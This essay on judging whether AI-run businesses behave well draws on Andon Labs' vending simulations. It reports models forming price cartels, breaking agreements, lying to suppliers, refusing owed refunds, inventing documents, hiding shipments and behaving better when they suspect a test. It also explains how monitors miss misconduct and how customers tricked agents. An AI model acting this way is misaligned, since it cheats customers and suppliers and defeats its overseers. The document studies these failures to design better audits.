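| $1.60 | $1.60 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Each machine earns $11 a day more under the agreement than in a price war, and customers pay 55 cents more per bottle. But A can earn another $12.60 on the day it undercuts B by a cent. If B only matches the new price, A then earns 20 cents a day less than under the agreement and loses its gain after 63 days. If B starts a price war instead, A earns $11 a day less and loses its gain on the second day. An agent that wants an agreement to last therefore has to threaten something worse than matching.

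Suppose A values each day's profit at δ times the previous day's, and B would answer any cheating with a permanent price war. A does at least as well by keeping the agreement if

13 / (1 − δ) ≥ 25.60 + 2δ / (1 − δ)

which works out to δ ≥ 0.53. An agent that cares only about its balance at the end of the year counts every day almost equally, so it should keep the agreement for most of the year. On the last day, however, nobody can retaliate, so both machines have reason to cheat. If both foresee that, they have no reason to hold back the day before, and the same reasoning carries back to the start. Real companies don't have a fixed last day, so the Arena may make price agreements look less stable than they would be in a real market.

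### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

Claude Opus 4.6 first drew attention to this behaviour in February 2026. Andon Labs called the model "highly motivated to win", and the magazine Inc. reproduces Andon Labs' list of its misconduct, which includes price collusion and taking advantage of a desperate rival. In one case, Opus 4.6 offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then decided not to pay it. Claude World, an unofficial site, adds that in its review of the year the model praised "Refund Avoidance" for saving hundreds of dollars. The model also got a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month from them alone, when it was also buying from the supplier's competitors. In the Arena, it recruited all three of its rivals into a cartel.

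Andon Labs found similar deception in Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the earlier models' deceptive or power-seeking behaviour in Opus 4.8. The model still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors, and it also earned less. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes the model as "Scared of getting caught", which makes the improvement harder to interpret. An agent that stays honest because it expects someone to check may behave differently when it thinks nobody will.

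Claude Fable 5 returned to the older pattern. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it was the only model to start price collusion in an Arena round against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations that Andon Labs uses internally. Fable 5 also planned to dictate a competitor's prices by supplying him with goods and "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

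Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It tried to divide the market by type of product and set minimum prices, often while planning to break the agreements. It offered rivals wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. It also planned to install a second machine, although its job was to run one. Opus 5 never lied directly to customers, but it deliberately ignored people who were owed refunds. It paid $8.54 in refunds across all six games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

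Across those games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. These counts suggest that other companies couldn't rely on Opus 5's promises, but they don't rank the models by harm. A model that makes more agreements has more to break, and breaking a price agreement usually lowers the price for customers.

Days before these results became known, Anthropic had described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Both findings could be correct, because a model can deceive people rarely across a developer's broad set of tests but often when profit is its only goal.

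### No cartels in September, but plenty of lies

In September 2026, Andon Labs ran four Arena games between Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. Unlike the previous group, none of the three colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

All three lied to suppliers, however. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In a solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a price of $1.00. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and claimed that its old distributor had charged those lower prices for months, although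 it had used that distributor for about three weeks.

GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, and wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments. Anthropic's newer model, Opus 5.5, had stopped fixing prices, but it still refused refunds and was still dishonest with suppliers and customers. An assessor who tested only for collusion would have missed this conduct.

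### Prices that rise without a message

Andon Labs could identify cartels because the agents wrote to each other about them. Economists have found that pricing programs can reach a similar result without communicating.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much profit to expect in the long run from each possible price, given the prices in the previous round. After each round, the program updates one entry:

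Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

In this rule, s is the set of prices from the previous round, a is the price the program chose, and π is the profit it made. α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. The last term is its current estimate of the best long-run profit, given the new prices s′. The rule has no term for rivals' interests or for agreements.

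The programs nevertheless learned to charge more than competing firms would. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The programs had discovered by trial and error the kind of punishment that the payoff table shows is needed. But learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, and a real shop can't experiment for that long in a market that keeps changing.

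Language models don't need that much practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms. The agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody told them to collude. Apparently harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The agents' written plans showed that they were concerned about avoiding price wars.

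There is also some evidence from real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations and inferred from pricing patterns which ones had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, their margins rose only if both had adopted it. If the software had only been better at predicting demand, a station should have gained even when its rival didn't use it. The study can't show how the programs raised prices, but it makes silent coordination a reasonable explanation. An absence of incriminating emails, as in the September games, is therefore weak evidence that customers paid a competitive price.

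### Training a model to win customers

In the Arena, the profit target is an instruction given to a model that has already been trained. Competition can also change the model itself if a developer trains it on whatever wins customers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this by optimising language models to win over simulated audiences in three competitive settings.

| Setting | Gain | What rose with it |
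|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Election campaigns | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models did this even though they had explicit instructions to stay truthful, so an owner may not be able to fix the problem by adding "be honest" to an agent's instructions. Holmström and Milgrom's model of bonuses predicts much the same thing, since the training rewarded sales but not honesty.

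The percentages are relative increases, so the severity of the problem depends on the starting rate. A rise of 188.6% could take disinformation from 1% of posts to about 2.9%, or from 20% to about 58%. The audiences were also simulated. Real customers can return a product that doesn't match its description, which would make deception less profitable, although they may not find out until after the sale. The results also don't show that deception caused the extra sales, because the models may have become more persuasive in honest ways as well.

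### Are the models only playing a game?

Many people would excuse the Arena's agents for the same reason they wouldn't call a poker player a liar for bluffing. The agents' instructions said to do whatever it takes, no real customer lost money, and the researchers acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation. On this view, the Arena measures how well a model plays a ruthless game, which reveals little about how it would treat real people.

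Real owners set profit targets too, which is the usual reply to this criticism. Anthropic told Claudius, the agent in its office shop, that "Your task is to generate profits" and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. But "whatever it takes" goes further, because most owners who ask for profit assume their manager will obey the law. The office shop also turned out very differently, since Claudius served real customers and its main fault was giving away discounts. However, it had no competitors to form a cartel with, and it ran on much older models.

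The agents in Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour trial are a closer match. They had real money and instructions to earn as much as possible, and one of them invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had never done. One agent's behaviour can't show how often this happens, but it shows that agents can be dishonest in pursuit of profit outside simulations too.

The instructions also can't explain why the models differ, because Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 had the same goal in the same game. Opus 5 colluded in every game, while Opus 5.5 refused to collude about thirty times. If "whatever it takes" allowed cartels, Opus 5.5 should have joined them too. It may have behaved better because it suspected that its honesty was being tested, but then it is hard to explain why it kept lying to suppliers.

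Opus 5's reasoning counts against the poker comparison. According to TechRepublic, it recognised at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law. It later proposed similar schemes anyway. A poker player doesn't consider whether bluffing is illegal, whereas Opus 5 treated real law as relevant to its decision, although it might have been acting the part of a businessman who worries about the law. Opus 4.8's fear of getting caught is similarly ambiguous. It suggests that the model took the consequences seriously, but not that it would have objected to cheating if there were none.

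Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs answers more cautiously that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that current models do. It seems right, then, that whoever wants to put such a model in charge of a business should have to show that it can tell the difference. The objection is a good reason not to expect real agents to form cartels as often as Opus 5 did in the Arena, but it doesn't justify giving an agent a profit target and assuming that it will keep to the law.

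Andon Labs could test the objection more directly by running two new versions of the same games. In one, the instructions would be to make a profit within the law. In the other, management would investigate complaints and impose fines. If the cartels disappeared in both, an owner could do a lot to prevent them with clear instructions and a working complaints process.

### Does honesty cost profit?

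A single lie can be profitable. If Opus 5.5 bought a hypothetical 1,000 sodas from the supplier that matched its fake price, it would save $350. The Arena also leaves out many of the consequences of lying. Its score stops at the end of the year, so a bad reputation after that doesn't affect it. A real customer who doesn't get a refund can also dispute the card payment or post a review.

Across models, though, the more dishonest ones don't reliably earn more. In the solo simulation, GPT-6 Astra earned more than Opus 5 or any of the September models and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. In the Arena, the model that broke the most agreements came second, and the one with the widest range of misconduct came last.

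| Arena round | Model | Final balance | Conduct towards rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | About $7,400 | Broke 2 agreements |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | About $7,000 | Broke 11 agreements |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | About $3,200 | Broke 1 agreement |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | $10,530 | No collusion |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,094 | No collusion |
| September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | $7,930 | No collusion, but lied to rivals |

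The three models that didn't collude made about $26,600 between them, and the three that did made about $17,600. This doesn't prove that collusion loses money, because the September models were newer and probably better at the rest of the job. Similarly, Opus 4.8 may have earned less for reasons other than better behavior. A post on X collected by Backlist cites the model's system card, which describes Opus 4.8 as weak against adversarial agents. That weakness could lose it money whether or not it cheated anyone else. Refusing to join cartels can't explain Opus 5.5's fall in solo earnings either, since the solo version has no rivals to collude with.

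To measure the cost of honesty, researchers would have to compare one model with itself, for instance by blocking any email that misquotes a price in half of its runs. Five or six runs wouldn't be enough. Andon Labs gives margins between $1,074 and $2,094 for the solo scores of GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5 and three other leading models. If a model's balance varied between runs with a standard deviation of $2,000, and honesty cost it $1,000 a year, the standard error of the difference with five runs of each kind would be about $1,265, which is larger than the effect. Researchers would need about 63 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. A solo run of Opus 5.5 costs $476, so all 126 runs would cost about $60,000.

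Opus 5 took part in cartels in all six of its games, and Opus 5.5 in none of its four. Although the samples are small, the difference is unlikely to be luck. If the choice of model made no difference, the six games with cartels would all be Opus 5's in only one of 210 possible arrangements. The opponents could explain part of the difference, because a cartel needs at least two willing members and the two models faced different rivals. Four games without a cartel also can't show that Opus 5.5 never colludes, since a model that colluded in a quarter of its games would have no cartels in four games about 32% of the time.

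## How to assess the alignment of an AI-run company

Anyone assessing an AI-run company has to choose a standard first, such as the owner's instructions, the law or customers' interests, because the same conduct can meet one standard and fail another. They then need several methods, since each one misses things that others can detect. For example, even a thousand Arena games without a cartel wouldn't show whether Claude Opus 5.5 would pay its staff on time.

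| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing each agent | A model, its instructions and tempting requests | How often the agent refuses | Harm that arises when agents combine their work |
| Simulating the company beside a single agent | The same task, facts and model for both | The gap between team and single agent | People and laws the simulation leaves out |
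| Reading messages and decisions | Emails, tool use, notes, written reasoning | How a decision came about | Plausible lies and unwritten motives |
| Checking outcomes | Refunds, wages, invoices, tax payments | Effects on real people | Harm nobody has noticed yet |
| Staged trials by outsiders | Testers with false stories and capped budgets | Which tricks work, and their cost | Treatment of honest customers |
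| Continuous monitoring | A live feed of messages and payments | Early warnings | Slow misconduct, and facts outside the feed |
| Outside audit | Full records, plus confirmation from banks and others | An independent opinion on a past period | Unrecorded conduct, and anything later |

### Testing the agents, then the company

An assessor might test the lamp shop's pricing agent by sending it 200 variations of an email in which a rival suggests that both shops charge $25. If the agent rarely refuses, that is a good reason to reject it. But even if it refuses every time, the shop could still fix prices, because a research agent and a pricing agent that each refuse to do so can still carry out most of a price-fixing scheme together.

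When an agent fails, the assessor should ask whether a better model would fix the problem. A post by Andon Labs, translated in *Andon Labs lance Pion*, separates blunders that should disappear as models improve from calculated behaviour that is likely to get worse. In its example of a blunder, Claude Sonnet 3.5 contacted the FBI during a vending simulation because it thought someone had hacked its bank account, whereas forming a cartel is calculated behaviour. According to the post, Anthropic changed its training after the Arena exposed collusion and deception, and Opus 4.8 deceived much less as a result. The Arena worked well as a warning, but it may now be a weaker test of Claude models if the training mainly changed how they behave in similar situations.

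To test the whole company, the assessor gives the same job to the team and to a single agent built on the same model. If both behave badly, the model or its instructions need to change, but if only the team does, the problem is in how it divides the work. The comparison takes many runs because agents behave differently from one run to the next. Shen and colleagues ran each consultancy scenario 15 times and each software task 50 times. They also found that simple review steps didn't make teams behave as well as single agents, so an owner who adds a reviewer should repeat the comparison to check whether that fixed the problem. A team that does no worse than a single agent may still be unacceptable, so the assessor also needs a minimum standard for both.

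### Following a decision through the records

Reading an agent's records can expose a lie that its customers would believe. In Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), Lukas Petersson asked a vending agent running on the open model gpt-oss-20b for its latest monthly safety inspection, which didn't exist. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had no such file, then sent him an invented link, inspection date and finding of no fire hazards.

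An assessor sometimes also needs facts from outside the conversation. An agent using GPT-5 claimed to have a program that filled an Amazon basket for a person to approve. When Axel, who works at Andon Labs, asked for details, the agent gave him a name and a list of inputs. Axel knew that the program didn't exist, but an outsider could easily have believed the answer. An assessor should therefore compare what agents write with a list of their real tools, permissions and transactions.

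### Asking the people the company deals with

Checks on outcomes are harder for an agent to fake, because the evidence comes from other people. Customers can say whether they received their refunds, and staff can show their payslips. Suppliers can share the emails in which the agent described competing offers, and the assessor can compare these with the company's invoices. The assessor can also compare the company's sales tax return with the card processor's totals.

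Satisfaction is a poor substitute for these checks. In April 2026 Anthropic ran a marketplace in which Claude bargained on behalf of 69 employees and completed 186 deals. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that Anthropic ran four versions side by side and that some did clearly better than others, but participants couldn't detect the difference. A customer who overpays may still be happy, so an assessor has to compare prices as well as review complaints.

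Luna's shop shows how hard it can be to judge from a distance how a company treats its workers. Fortune (2026) reports Petersson's claim that AI-run businesses are passing government labour inspections. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) classes Luna's shop as an AI incident because Luna made false statements and surveilled staff. Both could be accurate, since inspectors check for breaches of particular rules. blooloop quotes Andon Labs as saying that it employs the staff itself and guarantees their pay, so a clean wage record at the shop is evidence about Andon Labs as much as about Luna.

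Press reports leave even the shop's finances unclear. Entrepreneur reported that it was down $62,000 after four months. A month later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quoted an SFGate reporter who said that Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, a loss of $40,000. The two figures may cover different things, or one may be wrong. Someone with access to the bank statements could probably resolve the discrepancy.

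### Letting outsiders try to mislead it

Customers at Andon Labs' office machines usually tried to fool the agents several times a day. One persuaded an agent to sell him $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then paid the $1,000 out of the credit. Others copied an employee's name and profile on Slack and got an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but nobody received one because a person had to approve each purchase. The agent could see only names, so the fault was partly in its scaffold, and a test of the model alone would have missed it.

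An owner can limit the cost of such trials by having testers attack a simulated company first, then a real one with a small budget, and finally one with its normal budget. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that agents may have to pass through a sealed test environment before working in higher-risk sectors, but not in low-risk ones. That seems sensible, because a bad sale of snacks is much easier to reverse than a bad loan.

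These trials mainly show whether people can exploit the company, and provide much less evidence about whether it exploits them. An agent that refuses every refund would resist a tester's false complaint, but it would also cheat a customer whose lamp arrived broken. Testers therefore need to make honest claims as well as false ones.

### How Andon Labs monitored its machines

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines with more than 500 users. Its staff could read almost every customer conversation, but not all the agents' reasoning, tool use and messages to each other. It therefore had other language models watch the agents in real time and report obvious misconduct.

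Each of these oversight models reads only a short stretch of messages, called a window, because reading more would cost more. The windows overlap so that a boundary doesn't separate related messages. Suppose one window covers messages 1 to 50 and the next covers 41 to 90. If an agent promises a refund in message 48 and withdraws it in message 53, the second window contains both messages. But if the agent promises the refund in message 20 and denies it in message 300, no single window contains both.

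Andon Labs partly solves this by later exporting an agent's inputs and outputs in much larger, overlapping chunks and asking a reasoning model to look for misconduct. This review can find the contradiction in message 300, though perhaps after the customer has given up. It still can't establish whether a parcel left the warehouse if nothing in the history proves it. Andon Labs acknowledges that its real-time system lacks context and often can't verify whether an agent is telling the truth.

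Andon Labs also tries to draw out the agents' aims. Every day it prompts each agent to reflect on its goals and actions. It lets agents write private notes, which it tells them nobody else will see but which it monitors. It also has reasoning models summarize their reasoning, but expects that more capable models could work out which text it monitors and hide their motives. Later models may also have learned in training that the private notes are monitored, because Andon Labs has published the method.

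Human approval stopped an action before it happened, which none of this monitoring could do. One agent drafted an email asking MIT to license its newest algorithms, for a customer who was only pretending to have $1 million. A human reviewer blocked the email, which monitoring would have found only after it had been sent.

### What has changed with Pion

In September 2026, Andon Labs opened Pion, the platform it uses to run its own businesses, to outside owners on a waiting list. Pion's agents can use email, a phone, a browser, a secure command line and bank accounts. According to the Russian technology site iXBT.com (2026), the owner can step in at any level but gets updates through Andonos, an agent that also supervises the others. Andon Labs' own businesses on Pion still lose money.

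This arrangement saves the owner time, but it makes one agent responsible for both managing the work and reporting on it. If Andonos leaves a supplier's complaint out of an update, the owner may have no reason to open the supplier's emails. Owners should have a separate monitor that reads the original records and can contact them without going through Andonos.

Andon Labs' expectations have also changed. In the spring, it said it aimed to run such businesses first "while monitoring every interaction", Observer reported. It also predicted that people "will not be able to stay in the loop", in a statement quoted by blooloop, and it now calls automated monitoring its top priority. McRee (2026) argues in *numbat* that monitoring lags behind what agents can do, and that real-time monitoring tools aren't yet standard even at the laboratories that build the agents.

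Pion could still improve the evidence. Seven vending machines are too few to reveal a kind of misconduct that affects one company in a hundred. A thousand companies on one platform would probably be enough, if someone can detect the misconduct and is willing to publish the results.

### Outside audit and its financial model

Financial auditors have long had to judge companies whose managers may be lying to them. They test a sample of transactions, check whether the company's controls work, and ask banks directly how much money the company holds. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion it had reported turned out not to exist. An auditor who accepts documents from the company can miss a fraud that a call to the bank would expose.

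Direct confirmation matters even more when an agent can produce a convincing document in seconds. An auditor should also check an agent's account of its own controls. When Petersson asked another vending agent who made sure its prices were fair, the agent invented a pricing team with four named members, including a compliance officer, and claimed that the process was "documented and audited regularly".

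The auditor needs the complete message and payment records, the instructions and permissions in force on each date, and a record of which model the company was using at the time. The auditor also needs permission to contact customers, suppliers and staff. The auditor can use saved records to restore the agent to its state just before a decision, change one fact and see whether the decision changes.

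A company can keep accurate accounts and still be misaligned. If the lamp shop earns $900 a month through a price agreement, its books can still be accurate. The auditor therefore has to check the company's conduct against a written list of violations and report on it separately. The auditor also shouldn't depend on the owner for future work, since an owner who profits from violations may prefer an auditor who investigates less.

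### What a clean record proves

Suppose an assessor simulates 60 independent years of the lamp shop and finds no serious violation. If p is the true chance of a violation in a year, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If the true rate were higher than about 5%, a clean record would be less than 5% likely, so the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. For larger numbers of runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same upper limit as the exact calculation.

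| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible | Offenders among 1,000 such companies |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | About 50 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 1 |

The result does not rule out 50 offenders, but the true number could also be zero. The meaning of the 4.9% also depends on how long each run lasts. If each of the 60 runs covered a month, it would be a monthly rate, and a company with that rate would have a 45% chance of at least one violation in a year.

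The calculation assumes that the assessor notices every violation. If the checks catch only half of them, 60 clean runs are consistent with a true violation rate of almost 10%. Catching all violations instead of half would lower that figure about as much as doubling the number of tests.

The runs also have to be independent, which is difficult with copies of one model. Suppose the 60 runs consist of six situations repeated ten times each, and the correlation between runs of the same situation is 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 11 independent runs. The highest plausible rate then rises to about 24%. Running 60 different situations once each would be much more informative.

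Dependence also changes what happens after release. A 5% yearly rate could mean that about 50 of 1,000 companies misbehave every year, or that none do in most years but once in 20 years the same new situation leads all 1,000 to misbehave. A regulator could handle 50 offenders far more easily than 1,000 at once.

Finally, the record applies only to the company as it was during the test. A new model can behave differently from the old one, as Opus 5.5 did from Opus 5 in the Arena. New staff can also change the results. According to Slashdot, one clerk at Andon Market told IEEE Spectrum that he sometimes ignores Luna's request to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor. A more obedient replacement might go, and the shop would be worse off even though Luna hadn't changed.

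### When the model suspects a test

Even a large, varied test can be misleading if the AI can tell it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now several generations old, would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

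Recognising a test matters if it changes what the model does. Suppose an agent never commits a violation when it suspects a test, but does so in 5% of other runs. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs and 10% of real ones, its violation rate is 1% in testing and 4.5% in real use. It would have a 55% chance of getting through 60 test runs without a violation.

An assessor can compare how a model behaves in runs where it mentions a test with how it behaves in runs where it doesn't. A difference would be a warning, but finding none wouldn't prove much, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. More realistic tests also help, such as replaying real customers' emails with their personal details removed. Andon Labs chose to let office workers attack its agents constantly, which finds weaknesses quickly but is unlike how customers normally treat a shopkeeper. It said it might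 move to less hostile settings if models became aware of how unusual their situation was.

Tests before release are most useful for finding faults. Some of the evidence that an agent behaves well has to come from real business, where a violation can do harm. The owner can limit that harm by starting with small sums.

### Whether to trust a model as judge

No person can read everything a busy company's agents write, so most of these methods depend on language models to grade it. A model acting as a judge may give higher scores to longer answers, cautious wording or work by its own developer's models. To reduce these biases, Shen and colleagues averaged their seven judges' scores and had the judges summarise each proposal before scoring it for business value. They also reworded the instructions, repeated the scoring and had judges compare proposals in pairs.

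Those checks show whether the judges are consistent, but not whether they are right. Comparing their ratings with human ratings of 74 proposals is a better test of that. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.566, where 1 means that people and models ranked the proposals identically and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated. Excluding the single agents' 14 refusals raised it to 0.65. Only one person rated each proposal, so some of the disagreement may come from the human ratings. The judges seem good enough to compare large groups of proposals, but not to make a decision about a single proposal.

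Assessors can also use a human-rated sample to correct a judge's bias. On a 0-to-1 scale, the models' average was 0.13 higher than people's for single agents and 0.04 higher for teams. The gap between single agents and teams was therefore 0.43 in the models' ratings and 0.34 in people's. On thousands of other proposals, an assessor could subtract 0.13 from the models' scores for single agents and 0.04 from their scores for teams. The correction would be rough, because people used a four-point scale and the models a seven-point one.

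Searching for rare violations is harder. Suppose ten of 10,000 messages contain a violation, and a judge catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 2% of innocent messages. It flags about 209 messages, of which nine are violations. Checking all 209 by hand is feasible, but it won't show how many violations the judge missed. A small random sample of the other messages won't show this either, since only one in almost 10,000 contains a violation.

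The assessor can test an AI judge by planting known violations in copies of the company's records and counting how many it finds. If it finds 27 of 30, it probably catches between about 73% and 98% of violations like these. People should write the planted violations and make some of them subtle, because a judge that uses the same model as the agent running the company may overlook the same things.

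### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. They start with a claim, break it into smaller claims and give the evidence and assumptions behind each. A safety case has to justify what the owner plans to do next, unlike a financial audit, which gives an opinion about the past.

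For the lamp shop, the main claim might be that its agents can safely spend up to $600 at a time without approval. One supporting claim is that they can't exceed the limit, and the evidence is that the bank rejected every test payment above it. Another is that they rarely misuse smaller sums, and the evidence comes from the simulations and real trading. A third is that the owner would notice misuse within a day, and the evidence comes from the planted violations.

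*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy enough not to cause one even though it could. For a company, the argument from controls is much easier to support, because a control such as a bank's payment limit works whatever the agent's goals are. But a payment limit can't stop the agent from lying to a customer.

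The main danger is that the owner writes the case to support a conclusion they have already reached. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire in 2006 and 14 people died, an official review found its safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. Someone who gains nothing from approval should therefore look for reasons to reject the case.

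### Proposals for groups of agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) criticises testing AI systems alone when they will work among others. It identifies three main kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, as Skyfall's did when they kept handing the same task back and forth. In conflict, agents with different goals harm each other or people around them. In collusion, agents cooperate at someone else's expense, as in a price cartel.

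An assessor needs different tests for miscoordination, conflict and collusion among a company's AI agents. Giving the agents a shared goal and incomplete instructions can reveal miscoordination, while making them compete for scarce stock can reveal conflict. To find collusion, the assessor has to give them a way to profit by cooperating against customers. Because its agents cooperate well, a company might pass the miscoordination test but fail the collusion test.

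*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general intelligence might first appear in a network of narrower agents that delegate to each other and buy each other's skills. To detect this, it proposes tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents form. Testing only a company's own agents can therefore underestimate what the company can do with agents or people it hires.

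Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: market rules, safety measures for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market rules include separating agents from the open internet and real financial systems, and having people check agents' outputs before they affect the outside world. This would be effective, but a shop owner who had to approve every email wouldn't save much work. The proposal is meant for large future networks, so an ordinary shop could reserve such checks for large payments, contracts and messages to rivals.

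The layers also have to fail for different reasons, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Four layers that each miss 10% of dangerous actions let through only one in 10,000 if their misses are independent, but one in ten if they all depend on the same model and miss the same actions.

### A plan for one lamp shop

Suppose the shop sells lamps online and employs one clerk. Its agents can already spend $200 at a time without approval, and the owner is considering raising the limit to $600, up to a total of $2,000 a month. The owner first writes down what counts as a serious violation: breaking the law, lying to a customer or supplier about money, withholding a refund or wages, or hiding a record. The figures below are one reasonable choice, not an established standard.

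| Check | Result that would justify the higher limit |
|---|---|
| 300 different simulated months, with a single agent doing the same work for comparison | No serious violation, and no more minor faults than the single agent |
| Two weeks of attempts by ten outsiders to mislead the shop, mixed with honest claims | No payment over the limit, no invented document, every honest claim met |
| Three months of real trading at the old limit, with 30 planted violations in copies of the records | No serious violation, and the monitor catches at least 27 planted ones |
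| Calls to the clerk, every supplier and 50 customers | No debt or complaint missing from the shop's records |
| An outside audit of those three months | Bank, stock, tax and message records agree |

The simulations are the most expensive part. A simulated year of the vending business costs $476 with Opus 5.5, so 300 months would cost about $12,000, and probably more for a team. That is too much for a small shop. A platform such as Pion could run the simulations once for all the shops that use the same model and set-up, and let an outside assessor inspect the results. Each shop's owner would then pay only for the checks on the shop itself.

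If the shop passes everything, the owner raises only the payment limit. The agents still can't sign leases, dismiss the clerk or write to competitors without approval. A single serious violation stops the increase until somebody finds the cause and fixes it. The shop then has to pass 300 new situations, because the fix may work only on the old ones. If the model changes, the shop has to repeat the simulations and the outsiders' trial, and if the clerk changes, it has to go through another period of real trading at the old limit.

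Even after 300 months without a violation, the true violation rate could plausibly be as high as 1% a month. With spending capped at $2,000, such violations would lose the shop at most $20 a month on average. To keep the average loss that low with a $200,000 cap, the owner would need evidence that the rate was below 0.01%, which would take about 30,000 months without a violation and $1.2 million in model fees. Paying someone to approve the large purchases would be much cheaper.
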